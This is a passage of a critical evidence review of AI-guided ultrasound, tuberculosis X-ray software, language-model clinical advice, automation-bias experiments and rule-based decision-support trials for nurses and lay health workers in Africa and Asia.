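Other tools guide the user in moving the probe until it captures the view a specialist would want. *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues, 2025) tested one such tool with nurses, respiratory therapists and medical assistants at four sites. The software guides the user through eight zones of the chest and saves an image automatically once it is good enough. Each of 176 adults with shortness of breath had two examinations, one by a trained non-expert with the software and one by a lung ultrasound expert without it. Five experts judged the examinations without knowing who had done them. They found 98.3% of the non-experts' examinations good enough for diagnosis, which was not significantly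 different from the percentage for the experts' examinations.

This outcome measures image quality. It does not show that a nurse using the software would correctly diagnose fluid on the lungs, because the expert panel read the images. The software also marks streaks that can be a sign of fluid, but the study's main result does not measure the accuracy of those marks. A hospital with experts on call could use guided scanning as it stands, with nurses taking the images and experts reading them remotely. A clinic with nobody to read the images also needs software that interprets them.

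Guided scanning is easier to supervise than blind sweeps. A safe division of labour would require specialists to re-read a sample of a nurse's scans, and with guided scanning they can use the images she saved. A blind sweep may not include the standard views a sonographer measures, so checking it may require a second scan.

### Reading X-rays for tuberculosis

Many clinics have technicians who can take a chest X-ray but may have nobody to read it. Tuberculosis software scores each X-ray, and patients who score above a chosen threshold get further testing, usually of their sputum. In its 2021 screening guidelines, WHO said programmes could use such software in place of a human reader for people aged 15 and over.

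Wadie, Zakher and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 20 studies of AI with portable or bedside imaging, five of them on tuberculosis X-rays. The largest gap between software and radiologists was in township health centres in China, where the software detected 70 of 76 cases and the local radiologists detected 25. However, Wadie and colleagues rate that study at very high risk of bias. In a Zambian study that they rate at low risk, the software detected 87% of cases and ten radiologists averaged 76%, but the software cleared only 70% of the people without tuberculosis, compared with the radiologists' 82%. For the 1,827 people in the study, using the software would mean about 21 more cases found and 196 more people without the disease sent for testing. That may be worthwhile where sputum tests are cheap and plentiful.

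In a study in the Philippines, the software detected 95.6% of tuberculosis cases but correctly ruled out the disease in only 28% of people without it. It would have referred about three-quarters of those screened for a further test.

The review's figures do not support its claim that X-ray technicians in an Indian study outperformed radiologists. The review compares the software's sensitivity (the share of sick people it flagged) with the share of the radiologists' positive readings that were correct, and acknowledges in a note that this comparison is limited.

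A health worker with a positive result needs to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. This probability, the positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is among the people tested as well as on the software. The Chinese and Indian studies differed in both. The software in the Chinese study was more accurate, detecting 92% of tuberculosis cases and clearing 94.5% of people without the disease, compared with 88% and 85% in the Indian study. But only 2.1% of the people in the Chinese study had tuberculosis, compared with 53.7% in the Indian one. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the Indian software were as accurate on the Chinese patients as it was on the Indian ones.

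| Setting | People tested | With tuberculosis | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian study | 4,363 | 2,345 | 2,064 | 303 | 87% |
| Chinese study | 3,705 | 76 | 70 | 198 | 26% |
| Indian software, Chinese patients | 3,705 | 76 | about 67 | about 545 | 11% |

In China, nearly three out of four alarms were false, despite the better software, because many more healthy people could trigger one. Using the Indian software on the Chinese patients would cut its share of correct alarms from 87% to 11%, even if it read X-rays just as well.

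Negative results, unlike positive ones, were more reliable in the Chinese study than in the Indian study. In the Chinese study the software cleared 3,437 people and missed 6 cases among them, about one in 570. In the Indian study it cleared 1,996 and missed 281, about one in seven. A nurse in a village screening programme can therefore trust a negative result but should expect most positive results to be false. In a clinic for people who are already coughing and losing weight, a nurse should take positive results seriously and should not send a sick patient home just because the X-ray was clear.

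### One hour of training

Wadie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies covering about 78,000 patients in 15 countries. The median sensitivity was 93.6%, and the median specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the tool cleared) was 90.6%. In 13 of the studies, non-specialists did a task that specialists normally do. The median training time was one hour, and the reviewers concluded that "training requirements are remarkably minimal".

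That figure comes from only six studies. Users had 30 minutes of training in two of them, an hour in two, two to four days in one and six months in one. Some of the studies with short training reported perfect results, but in very few patients. In one, a medical student with 30 minutes' training classified breast masses without error in 32 patients, but only about two would have had the disease at the stated prevalence of 6%. In another, users with an hour's training found all six blood clots among 53 patients. A method that missed one clot in four would still find all six about 18% of the time.

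In the study with six months of training, Romanian family physicians learned to scan the heart. It was much larger, with 1,780 patients, and Wadie and colleagues judge it the least prone to bias of the six. They found no clear link between longer training and better results, but scanning a heart is harder than pressing a probe against a leg to look for a clot, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether more practice would help.

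In a study of breast ultrasound in Mexico, AI software detected 95% of cancers and cleared 79% of women without cancer when it analysed images from standard equipment. On images that research coordinators took with portable devices after 30 minutes' training, it detected 86% and cleared only 33%. Both the equipment and the user changed, so the study does not show how much each contributed to the difference. But a district buying portable scanners for its nurses would also be changing both, and should expect accuracy closer to the second result.

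Wadie and colleagues rate 14 of the 20 studies at high or very high risk of bias. The most common problem, also in 14 studies, was that some patients never had the reference test or had a different one. Suppose 20 people in a village have tuberculosis and the software flags 15 of them. If only people with a positive reading have a sputum test, the other five go undetected, and the software seems to have caught every case when it missed a quarter. Half the studies also chose patients in ways that could distort the results, such as by taking whoever was convenient. Six set the threshold for a positive result after seeing the data, and some excluded more than a fifth of enrolled patients.

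The review therefore rates the certainty of the evidence as very low, meaning the tools' true accuracy could be quite different. In the six studies with less bias, median sensitivity was 90% and median specificity 85%. Wadie and colleagues take this as a sign that the main conclusions hold. Sensitivity does hold up fairly well, but the share of people without the disease who get a false alarm rises from about 9% to 15%, which is a large increase for a clinic that has to follow up each one.

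The low rating does not apply to the blind-sweep studies from Lusaka, Chapel Hill, Chicago and Nairobi, because none of them is among the 20 studies. Stringer and colleagues avoided the most common fault because every woman's pregnancy had already been reliably dated before a novice scanned her.

### From an accurate reading to better care

Even a well-run accuracy study measures only how well a tool does the task it was built for. A sonographer measuring a baby's head may also notice a second baby or a placenta lying across the cervix, but a tool that estimates gestational age reports only the age. Global Health Labs had to build separate models for age, position, weight and twins, and its twin model missed about one twin pregnancy in ten. It lists the placenta's position and pre-eclampsia as further problems. Schott and colleagues found that blind sweeps had been little tested for detecting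 fetal abnormalities. A woman who hears that her scan went well may reasonably think someone has checked for these things, and may be less likely to travel for a full scan.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the blind-sweep tool for a narrower use than the research might suggest. The University of North Carolina licensed the tool to the ultrasound company Butterfly Network, and UNC School of Medicine's *UNC Innovation in AI-Enabled Ultrasound Receives FDA Clearance* (2026) says it works "without the need for expert image acquisition or interpretation". The clearance document, reproduced in Innolitics' *K252148 · Butterfly Network, Inc. · IYN · Mar 27, 2026 · Radiology* (2026), limits the tool to trained health professionals and says its estimate of gestational age is not for managing a pregnancy or planning a delivery. In the company's supporting test, seven physicians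 and six sonographers scanned 111 women in the United States. Clinicians in Malawi and Uganda were using the tool before it had US clearance, according to AuntMinnie's *Butterfly releases AI-based gestational age POCUS app*.

In Zambia, nurses, midwives and clinical officers do use AI-enabled ultrasound to guide care. *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound* (Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in six antenatal clinics where they scan women during ordinary visits, tell each woman her due date and write it on her antenatal card for later decisions. The US label does not bind Zambian clinics, and a midwife who would otherwise rely on a woman's uncertain memory of her last period has a better reason to use the tool than an American obstetrician does. But an error does more harm if she acts on the estimate. Errors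 can also do more harm when a device gives a result with no specialist review, as some that screen for diabetic eye disease do.

The Zambian evaluation will fill some of the gaps left by accuracy studies. About every four months, researchers interview staff, time visits, survey patients and check clinic registers to see how many women staff referred elsewhere and why. That should show whether scanning fits into a busy clinic. It will be harder to tell whether the tool changed referrals, because the researchers compare each clinic with its own past. The programme also supplied probes, training, supervision and mobile data, which an ordinary clinic would have to find for itself. The researchers assume that better pregnancy dating will lead to better decisions for mother and baby, but they don't follow births to check.

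A referral helps only if the woman can make the journey and the hospital can treat her. Accuracy studies end before that point, as did all the studies that Wadie and colleagues reviewed. Four of these recorded what clinicians did after seeing the AI's result, but none measured whether patients were healthier, although several followed thousands of people in working services. *Research progress of artificial intelligence applications in obstetrics*, a review from November 2026, likewise finds much less evidence on the health of mothers and babies than on technical performance. No completed trial of AI-guided ultrasound appears to have reported birth outcomes. The slides from Global Health Labs nevertheless call AI ultrasound a "key driver" of a plan to avert 1.7 million deaths by 2040. That number is a projection, and it depends on the scan, referral and treatment all working.

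*Routine antenatal ultrasound by nurse-midwives in rural Kenya* describes a comparison of seven primary care facilities in Kilifi County that received ultrasound with seven that gave standard care. The nurse-midwives apparently scanned without AI. A trial of the blind sweep could add a third group of facilities, where staff scan with the AI tool, and follow every woman through to the birth. This would separate the benefit of the software from the benefit of having a scanner.

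## Experiments on written cases: right and wrong advice

A nurse who cannot read a scan has to accept the scanner's estimate of the age of a pregnancy, but a health worker who gets advice about a diagnosis or treatment usually has her own opinion and must decide whether to change it. To study that decision, researchers give clinicians or students written descriptions of patients, often called vignettes, and ask what they would do with and without advice. Because the researchers know the right answer and control whether the advice is right, they can measure how often people give up a wrong answer for right advice (a in the earlier formula) and a right answer for wrong advice (b). These rates are very hard to measure in a clinic, because nobody may ever find out which decisions were right.

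Because the experimenter chooses how often the advice is wrong, these experiments don't measure how often a real tool is wrong. Researchers measure that by testing the model by itself.

### Language models answering alone

The most relevant test of this kind is Rutunda, Williams and colleagues' *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026). In four Rwandan districts, 101 community health workers recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Nurses excluded about a fifth for reasons such as missing information or inaudible recordings, which left 5,609. Rwandan general practitioners, senior nurses and five language models wrote answers, and experts scored the answers to a sample of about 500 questions on 11 criteria, each from 1 to 5.

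The best two models, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5. Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average. When the researchers asked the models questions in Kinyarwanda instead of English, one model produced nothing usable, and the other four lost 0.15 points on average but still outscored the clinicians. Some of the lead may come from style, since the experts seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers. The clinicians' brief answers scored worst for leaving out important information.

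An answer from a general practitioner cost $5.43 and one from a nurse $3.80, while one from a model cost less than half a cent, over 500 times less. The model's price does not include checking. Rutunda and colleagues paid their experts $9.17 per assessment. Even at a tenth of that rate, each check would cost about 200 times as much as the model's answer. They calculate that, at this reduced rate, checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers would cost more than $13 million a year.

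A good answer to a written question does not guarantee good care. The researchers had trained these workers to ask complete questions, and the nurses had removed the poor ones. In practice, a nurse who describes a fever and a headache but has not taken the woman's blood pressure may get an excellent answer about malaria that misses high blood pressure. The study also allowed only one question and one answer, with no follow-up questions about missing details. Workers may also not follow the advice. Even doctors do not always benefit from a good model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study of written cases in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone.

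Models look less impressive when they have to choose an action. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 200 invented Nigerian patients with fever and asked whether to refer each one immediately, refer them the same day or treat them at the health centre. Four models gave readable answers, which were right in 39% to 67.5% of cases. No model recommended treating an emergency at the health centre, which the paper counts as a perfect safety score. However, half the cases were emergencies, so a program that always answered "refer immediately" would get the same safety score and 50% accuracy, higher than two of the four models. The other two models almost never answered in the required format, and the scoring counted that as safe too. One author set all the right answers without a panel of physicians to check them, and he also develops a clinical tool that runs on the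 best-scoring model.

### Harm from wrong advice

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students who had not yet started clinical training to work without AI, with correct explanations, or with wrong explanations that sounded authoritative. An editorial by Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, describes the test as 25 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US licensing exam. The misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly raise it. Students who read the misleading explanations also tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong, so they would have had little reason to ask for help.

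The trial's evidence that wrong advice did harm is more convincing than its evidence that right advice brought no benefit. With 111 students in three groups, the trial could have missed a modest gain, and students in a Swedish experiment did improve with right advice. A single test also cannot detect never-skilling, the failure to develop a skill in the first place, which would take months or years to appear.

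Practising doctors are also vulnerable to wrong advice, even after training in how to use AI. Akhtar (2025) registered a Pakistani trial of this question in *Trust or Verify?* before it began, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the reasoning.

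| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the flawed advice lowered the reasoning score on the other three by about 28 points and first-choice accuracy by about 37. Reading the advice was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70% of the doctors in both groups did so, so the effect on those who read it may have been larger. The trial was too small to show much about which doctors were most affected. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

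*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an American experiment in which 259 hospital clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, using written cases drawn from real records. Each clinician treated three patients alone and then six with AI, which scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. On the decisions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time after seeing its prediction. Because everyone did the unaided cases first, tiredness may account for a little of the drop.

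### Does experience protect?

Less experienced people tend to follow wrong advice more often, but they do not reliably gain more from right advice. The clearest figures come from a Swedish study, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025). In it, 259 primary care doctors and medical students made a diagnosis from each of 21 eardrum photographs, first alone and then with suggestions from a fictitious AI. The suggestions were right for 18 images and wrong for three.

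| Clinical experience | Accuracy when the AI was right: alone → with AI | Accuracy when the AI was wrong: alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| 5 years or less | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6–10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

Every group gained 14 to 17 points from right advice and lost 15 to 20 from wrong advice. The most experienced doctors lost the most points because they started with more right answers, which was also the main way their experience helped them. They lost about a third of those answers, while the students lost half of theirs.

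Overall, the Swedish participants were poor at telling good advice from bad. They ended up wrong 54% of the time when the AI contradicted a right answer, and right 51% of the time when it corrected a wrong one, by the paper's count of individual decisions. (That count implies 70% accuracy with AI, but the paper reports 75% elsewhere, so the 51% may be too low.) Specialists seem to do better in their own field. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians on written skin questions, with a language model that cited its sources. The physicians accepted right advice in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong, and abandoned a right answer for wrong advice in 35%. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but most workers in task-shifting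 are in a position closer to that of a general practitioner looking at an eardrum than that of a dermatologist answering questions about skin.

Experience made a larger difference among radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. All groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly and very experienced readers 45.5%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an experiment with written breast-imaging cases in which more advanced training also protected strongly against wrong advice, although only 20 residents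 took part.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim for medical expertise, which they call a "cognitive firewall". They asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles and 153 primary care doctors to name a wider range of skin diseases. Wrong AI advice lowered the lay people's accuracy by 15 to 21 percentage points, depending on how the AI explained its advice, but barely affected the doctors' accuracy. However, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so the small effect may reflect how few right answers they had to lose rather than resistance to wrong advice.

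In the same study, 320 medical students did the doctors' task, and more of them were "deferential", meaning they were right only on cases where the AI was right. This measure has a similar weakness, since someone who knows very little about skin disease will fit the description without deferring to anyone. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the most deferential users also performed worst without AI, which follows partly from the definition.

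Seniority, too, is only a rough guide to who benefits. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors diagnose written cases before and after seeing a Google model's answer. Consultants improved from 83% to 87% and fellows from 78% to 86%, while residents, the most junior group, went from 90% to 89%. There were only three doctors in each grade, and these residents happened to be more accurate than the model, which scored 83%, so they had little to learn from it. In most health centres, the model would be more accurate than the clinicians.

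Few experiments involve the workers with the least training. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) describes earlier research in which India's village health workers, known as ASHAs, often treated AI as infallible. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) tested 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan. Most had a secondary education, and the group averaged about 15 years in the job. The women read mocked-up chatbot answers, half of them wrong, and said whether they would follow each one. Four versions of the chatbot gave the same information in different voices.

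The ASHAs much preferred the chatbot version that told stories about fellow workers, and they often trusted its wrong advice. They liked the version that spoke for the health department least, but they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In one case, a woman wants to give birth in hospital and her family objects. The storytelling version's wrong answer was that a colleague from the worker's own health centre had met the same resistance and stopped counselling the family. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that following a colleague's example is usually sensible, which is why a chatbot that imitates a colleague is risky. The 244 answers included only about 15 for each combination of version, difficulty and correctness, so the exact rates are uncertain. The ASHAs did not first answer the questions without the chatbot, so the study cannot show how many of their decisions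 the wrong advice made worse.

### Explanations, citations and training

Explanations mostly made the AI's advice more persuasive to the lay people in the skin study, although developers often hope that explanations will help users notice bad reasoning. When the AI gave only a prediction and its confidence, right advice raised accuracy by 8.6 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.6. When a language model explained the prediction in words, right advice raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1. Because the AI was right in ten cases out of twelve, the explained version raised accuracy more on average, by 7.7 points against 4.8. It would do worse than the bare prediction if the AI were wrong in more than about 42% of cases, or at a lower error rate if a missed melanoma counts for more than a false alarm.

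The prediction alone helped the primary care doctors at least as much as any explanation did. Explanations have also failed to help other clinicians catch mistakes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

Readers can check an AI model's citations, and in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues the citations were a useful signal of whether the model was right. It was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question saw support in at least one source, and 66% when they did not. But the physicians relied heavily on this signal. When they thought a source supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The citations may not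 have caused the whole difference, because the researchers did not assign them at random and physicians who were already unsure of their answer may have been more likely to see support. A community health worker would presumably find it harder than a dermatologist to judge whether a medical paper supports a claim.

There is little evidence that training helps. The 20-hour course did not fully protect the Pakistani doctors from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but every doctor in the trial had taken it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* compared physicians with and without an exercise meant to adjust their trust in an AI's list of diagnoses. The exercise made no difference to the physicians' accuracy, and those who did it still overestimated the AI's accuracy by about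 30%.

Asking for the worker's own answer first may help more. Xu and colleagues found that the share of primary care doctors they classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the doctors saw the AI's prediction and a written explanation before making a diagnosis than when they gave their own diagnosis first. But final accuracy was about the same in either order, so the finding only modestly supports the sequence used in the Nigerian clinics, where health workers draft a plan before they see any feedback.

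A tool could also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with about half of their clinicians, who saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of its wrong predictions. Withholding them recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and the clinicians left more patients without treatment they needed than when they worked without AI. Perhaps some took the message as a hint that nothing was wrong with the patient. Real software would do worse, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide.

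### Few cases, planted errors and no patient

Much of this evidence rests on a few wrong suggestions, with three flawed cases in the Pakistani study and three images in the Swedish one. A different choice of errors could have changed either result considerably. In the Swedish study, the AI was wrong about images that people already found hard. Their unaided accuracy was 41% on these images and 67% on the rest. This is realistic if software and doctors struggle with the same patients, but the researchers chose which images the AI would get wrong.

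The error rates are artificial too. The advice was wrong for one image in seven in Sweden, and half the time for the ASHAs and the Pakistani doctors who received flawed advice. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, so fewer patients would be harmed. But people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one, and an experiment lasting an hour or two cannot detect that. The error rate in the study by Chanda and colleagues is more realistic because the errors were the model's own.

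Written cases involve no real patient, which could bias the results in either direction. They supply the history, examination findings and test results, which a nurse in a clinic would have to obtain herself, perhaps with a queue outside. But in a clinic she could also check doubtful advice by measuring the blood pressure again, testing the urine or phoning a colleague. The Swedish doctors had 30 seconds with a still photograph and two short sentences about an 18-month-old with earache and a cold, and they could not look in the other ear. Participants also know that no child will suffer if they are wrong. To learn how often clinicians act on harmful advice that nobody planted, researchers have to study working clinics.

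## Trials of rule-based support for nurses and community health workers

Rule-based tools use fixed rules, not machine learning, and give the same advice whenever a worker enters the same findings. Trials of these tools are still some of the best evidence on task-shifting with software, because they followed real patients and, in two of them, lay workers took over a task from clinic staff.

Fixed rules make such a tool rigid, but they also make it predictable and let a health ministry inspect it completely before anyone uses it. *The Tools for Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (TIMCI) study protocol* describes how ePOCT+, a tool for treating sick children, is developed and reviewed. Groups in each country draft the rules from national guidelines, the ministry approves them, and programmers turn them into a tablet application. The team tests the application on written cases and then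 with health workers.

### Lay workers who prescribe in Lesotho

Gerber, Sanchez-Samaniego and colleagues tested whether lay workers in Lesotho could treat high blood pressure on their own (*Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled hypertension*, 2026). Each of 103 mountain villages elected one worker. Such workers normally promote health, monitor children's growth and refer people for HIV and tuberculosis care. For the trial, all of them trained for a week in collecting data and screening for high blood pressure, and those in the intervention villages trained for two more days in treating it.

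The trial randomly assigned half the villages to treatment by the lay worker and half to referral to the nearest clinic. The workers screened 6,641 adults at home and enrolled 547 whose blood pressure was 140/90 or higher. More than half the villages were over 10 km from a clinic or cut off from it by a mountain or river. *Empowering Community Health Workers With Scripted Medicine*, a paper on the application's design, describes the aim as treating uncomplicated cases in the village and sparing people the journey.

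Gerber, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based management of arterial hypertension and cardiovascular risk factors*, set out the steps of treatment in the trial's protocol. Suppose a woman of 62 lives in an intervention village. The worker comes to her home with a tablet and an automatic cuff, lets her sit quietly for five minutes and measures her blood pressure three times. The average of the last two readings is 156/98. That is not yet a diagnosis, so the worker returns on another day and gets a similar result. (At 180/110 or above, a second reading half an hour later would be enough.)

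The application then guides the worker through a check for warning signs and for reasons to avoid the drugs. If there are none, it recommends a single pill that combines low doses of amlodipine and hydrochlorothiazide, two common blood-pressure drugs. The worker hands over the pills from a stock she collects at a monthly clinic meeting. If the woman's blood pressure is still too high at a later visit, the software recommends a pill of twice the strength. If that fails too, it recommends referral to the clinic. It also recommends referral at any stage if there are side effects, warning signs or an unclear diagnosis. The woman can also choose to go to the clinic at any time.

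The worker has to measure blood pressure correctly, notice symptoms and persuade people who feel well to take a pill every day. She doesn't have to choose between drugs, calculate a dose or judge when a case is too difficult. The trial excluded pregnant women, so its results can't guide the care of a pregnant woman with a reading of 150/100.

After a year, 58% of patients in the intervention villages had a blood pressure below 140/90, compared with 48% in the control villages. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.52 (95% interval 1.01 to 2.29). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the true benefit could be anything from negligible to large. The researchers counted patients without a final measurement as uncontrolled (44 in the intervention villages and 34 in the control villages). Among patients with a final measurement, 69% in the intervention villages and 55% in the control villages were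 below 140/90.

The gain probably came from getting people onto treatment. Of those taking no blood-pressure medicine at the start, 88% in the intervention villages began it, compared with 37% in the control villages. Patients on treatment were no better at taking it in the intervention villages, where 78% reported missing no dose in the past four days, compared with 88% in the control villages, a difference that could be due to chance. Price is unlikely to explain why so few control patients started, since *Untreated, uncontrolled and below-target hypertension in southern Africa* reports that Lesotho's nurse-led clinics treat high blood pressure for free.

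Few patients needed referral under the rules. Of the 220 people in care in the intervention villages at 12 months, 190 were still with their lay worker. The other 30 had moved to a clinic, 12 because the stronger pill was not enough, three because they could not tolerate the drugs, and 15 because they preferred the clinic.

Gerber and colleagues found no relevant difference in safety. Three patients died in the intervention villages and six in the control villages. Nine patients in the intervention villages, and none in the control villages, had ankle swelling from amlodipine, which went away when they changed drugs. A trial of this size could easily miss a rare but serious harm. The rules also prescribed the same two drugs for everyone, although patients with diabetes or kidney disease would have done better on a different drug.

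The main weakness is that the workers who gave the treatment also measured the result. The cuff was automatic and the application averaged the readings, which left little room for bias, but a worker hoping for a good result could still have let a patient rest a little longer before the measurement. Blood pressure also varies from day to day, and people chosen for a high reading tend to have a lower one later. The upper number fell by almost 14 points over the year in the control villages and by about 19 in the intervention villages, so without a control group the whole 19-point fall would have been attributed to the lay workers.

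Most earlier programmes left prescribing to someone with more training. In South Africa, Siedner, Magula and colleagues (2025) tested home care in which community health workers collected readings and delivered medicine while a nurse made the decisions remotely, aided by an application. In a trial of nearly 34,000 people in rural China, "village doctors" prescribed independently, and their patients had fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths. But village doctors have three years of medical education or 20 years of practice, so the Lesotho trial is the better guide to what lay workers can do, although it was too small and short to show whether patients lived longer.

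### Diabetes and HIV care in the same districts

The same lay workers also treated type 2 diabetes, with less conclusive results. *Community health worker-led versus facility-based type 2 diabetes care in rural Lesotho* (Gerber, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that started patients on a low dose of metformin, the standard first drug, and raised it weekly. The application recommended referral if blood sugar stayed high on the maximum dose. For complicated diabetes, it instructed workers to consult a professional before starting treatment.

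The team needed 240 patients for its main analysis but found only 103, because diabetes was less common than expected. After a year, HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 6.5% in the intervention villages and 7.1% in the control villages. The adjusted difference was −0.46 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.14 to 0.22, so the result is compatible with a useful benefit or with none. Measurement bias is less of a concern here, because study staff who had not delivered the care did the HbA1c tests.

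As with blood pressure, many more untreated patients began diabetes treatment when the lay worker could supply it (81% against 41%). But lay workers could manage a smaller share of people with diabetes than of those with high blood pressure. Of all 99 patients receiving diabetes care in the intervention villages after a year, including those with complicated treatment, only 52 were with their lay worker. The rest were at a clinic, and most of them had already been treated there when the trial began.

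A third trial, VITAL, tested support for nurses in rural Lesotho, who already run HIV clinics. *Integrating clinical decision support and mobile health for differentiated HIV service delivery* (2026) reports that the trial enrolled 5,809 adults at 18 clinics. In one group of clinics, nurses had decision support, and patients had text messages, telemedicine and the option of collecting several months' medicine at once. The other clinics had digital records without the decision support.

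After two years, 77.9% of patients in the supported group were still in care with the virus suppressed, compared with 74.3% in the other group (adjusted odds ratio 1.18, interval 0.95 to 1.46). This met the trial's goal of showing that the new service was not appreciably worse, but did not show that it was better. Worse results had been a concern because patients with months of medicine at home see a nurse less often. Fewer patients in the supported group dropped out of care (4.6% against 7.1%), and deaths were similar. National treatment guidelines changed during the trial, which may have narrowed the difference between the groups.

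### Fewer antibiotics for sick children

ePOCT+ deals with a task that nurses and clinical officers do all day, treating children with fevers, coughs and diarrhoea. Many of these children get antibiotics they do not need, which encourages resistant bacteria. The application prompts the health worker to check particular symptoms and signs, says when to do a test, and then proposes a diagnosis and treatment. One of the tests measures C-reactive protein, a substance in the blood that rises with inflammation and can help to show whether a child needs an antibiotic. The health worker can overrule any of the advice.

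Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, randomly assigned 40 Tanzanian health facilities to ePOCT+ or usual care and recorded 44,306 consultations. Staff prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of first consultations with ePOCT+ and 70.1% with usual care. A week later, 3.7% of children in the ePOCT+ group and 3.8% in the usual care group had not improved or had been to hospital unexpectedly. The trial could have detected a moderate increase in such failures. There were too few deaths to compare, nine in one group and eleven in the other.

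The 23.2% figure covers only consultations in which staff completed the record. Staff did not use the tool for about a quarter of the children in the ePOCT+ facilities. If every child with an incomplete record had received an antibiotic, the difference between the groups would shrink from 46 percentage points to 34, which is still very large.

In *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026) found almost the same thing among nurses in 32 Rwandan health centres. Antibiotic prescribing was 24.5% with ePOCT+ and 70.5% without it, or 43% and 80% if incomplete records count as prescriptions. The researchers allocated the centres by area, not at random. They introduced the tool in the second half of the centres after five months, so they could also compare those centres before and after.

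The share of children who failed to recover was similar, but more children went to hospital in the centres that had ePOCT+ first (1.9% against 1.1%). Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that those centres already had sicker children, because the before-and-after comparison showed no clear difference. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because hospital admissions among all children followed up rose by about a third after the tool arrived, and the rise was barely statistically significant. Some extra admissions could be a good sign if the tool helped nurses to recognise severe illness. The randomised Tanzanian trial is stronger evidence on safety, and there the share of children admitted later without a referral was 0.4% in both groups.

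Referrals often failed. In Rwanda, fewer than 15% of the children whom nurses wanted to refer were admitted to hospital within a week, and in Tanzania about one in five or six were.

### Answers without examinations

Staff using ePOCT+ often skipped the examinations its advice relied on. In *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2024) sent observers to 18 of the Tanzanian facilities to watch 450 consultations with children under five. Guidelines list 14 main symptoms and signs to check. Staff using ePOCT+ checked 46% of those that applied, compared with 26% in the usual-care group.

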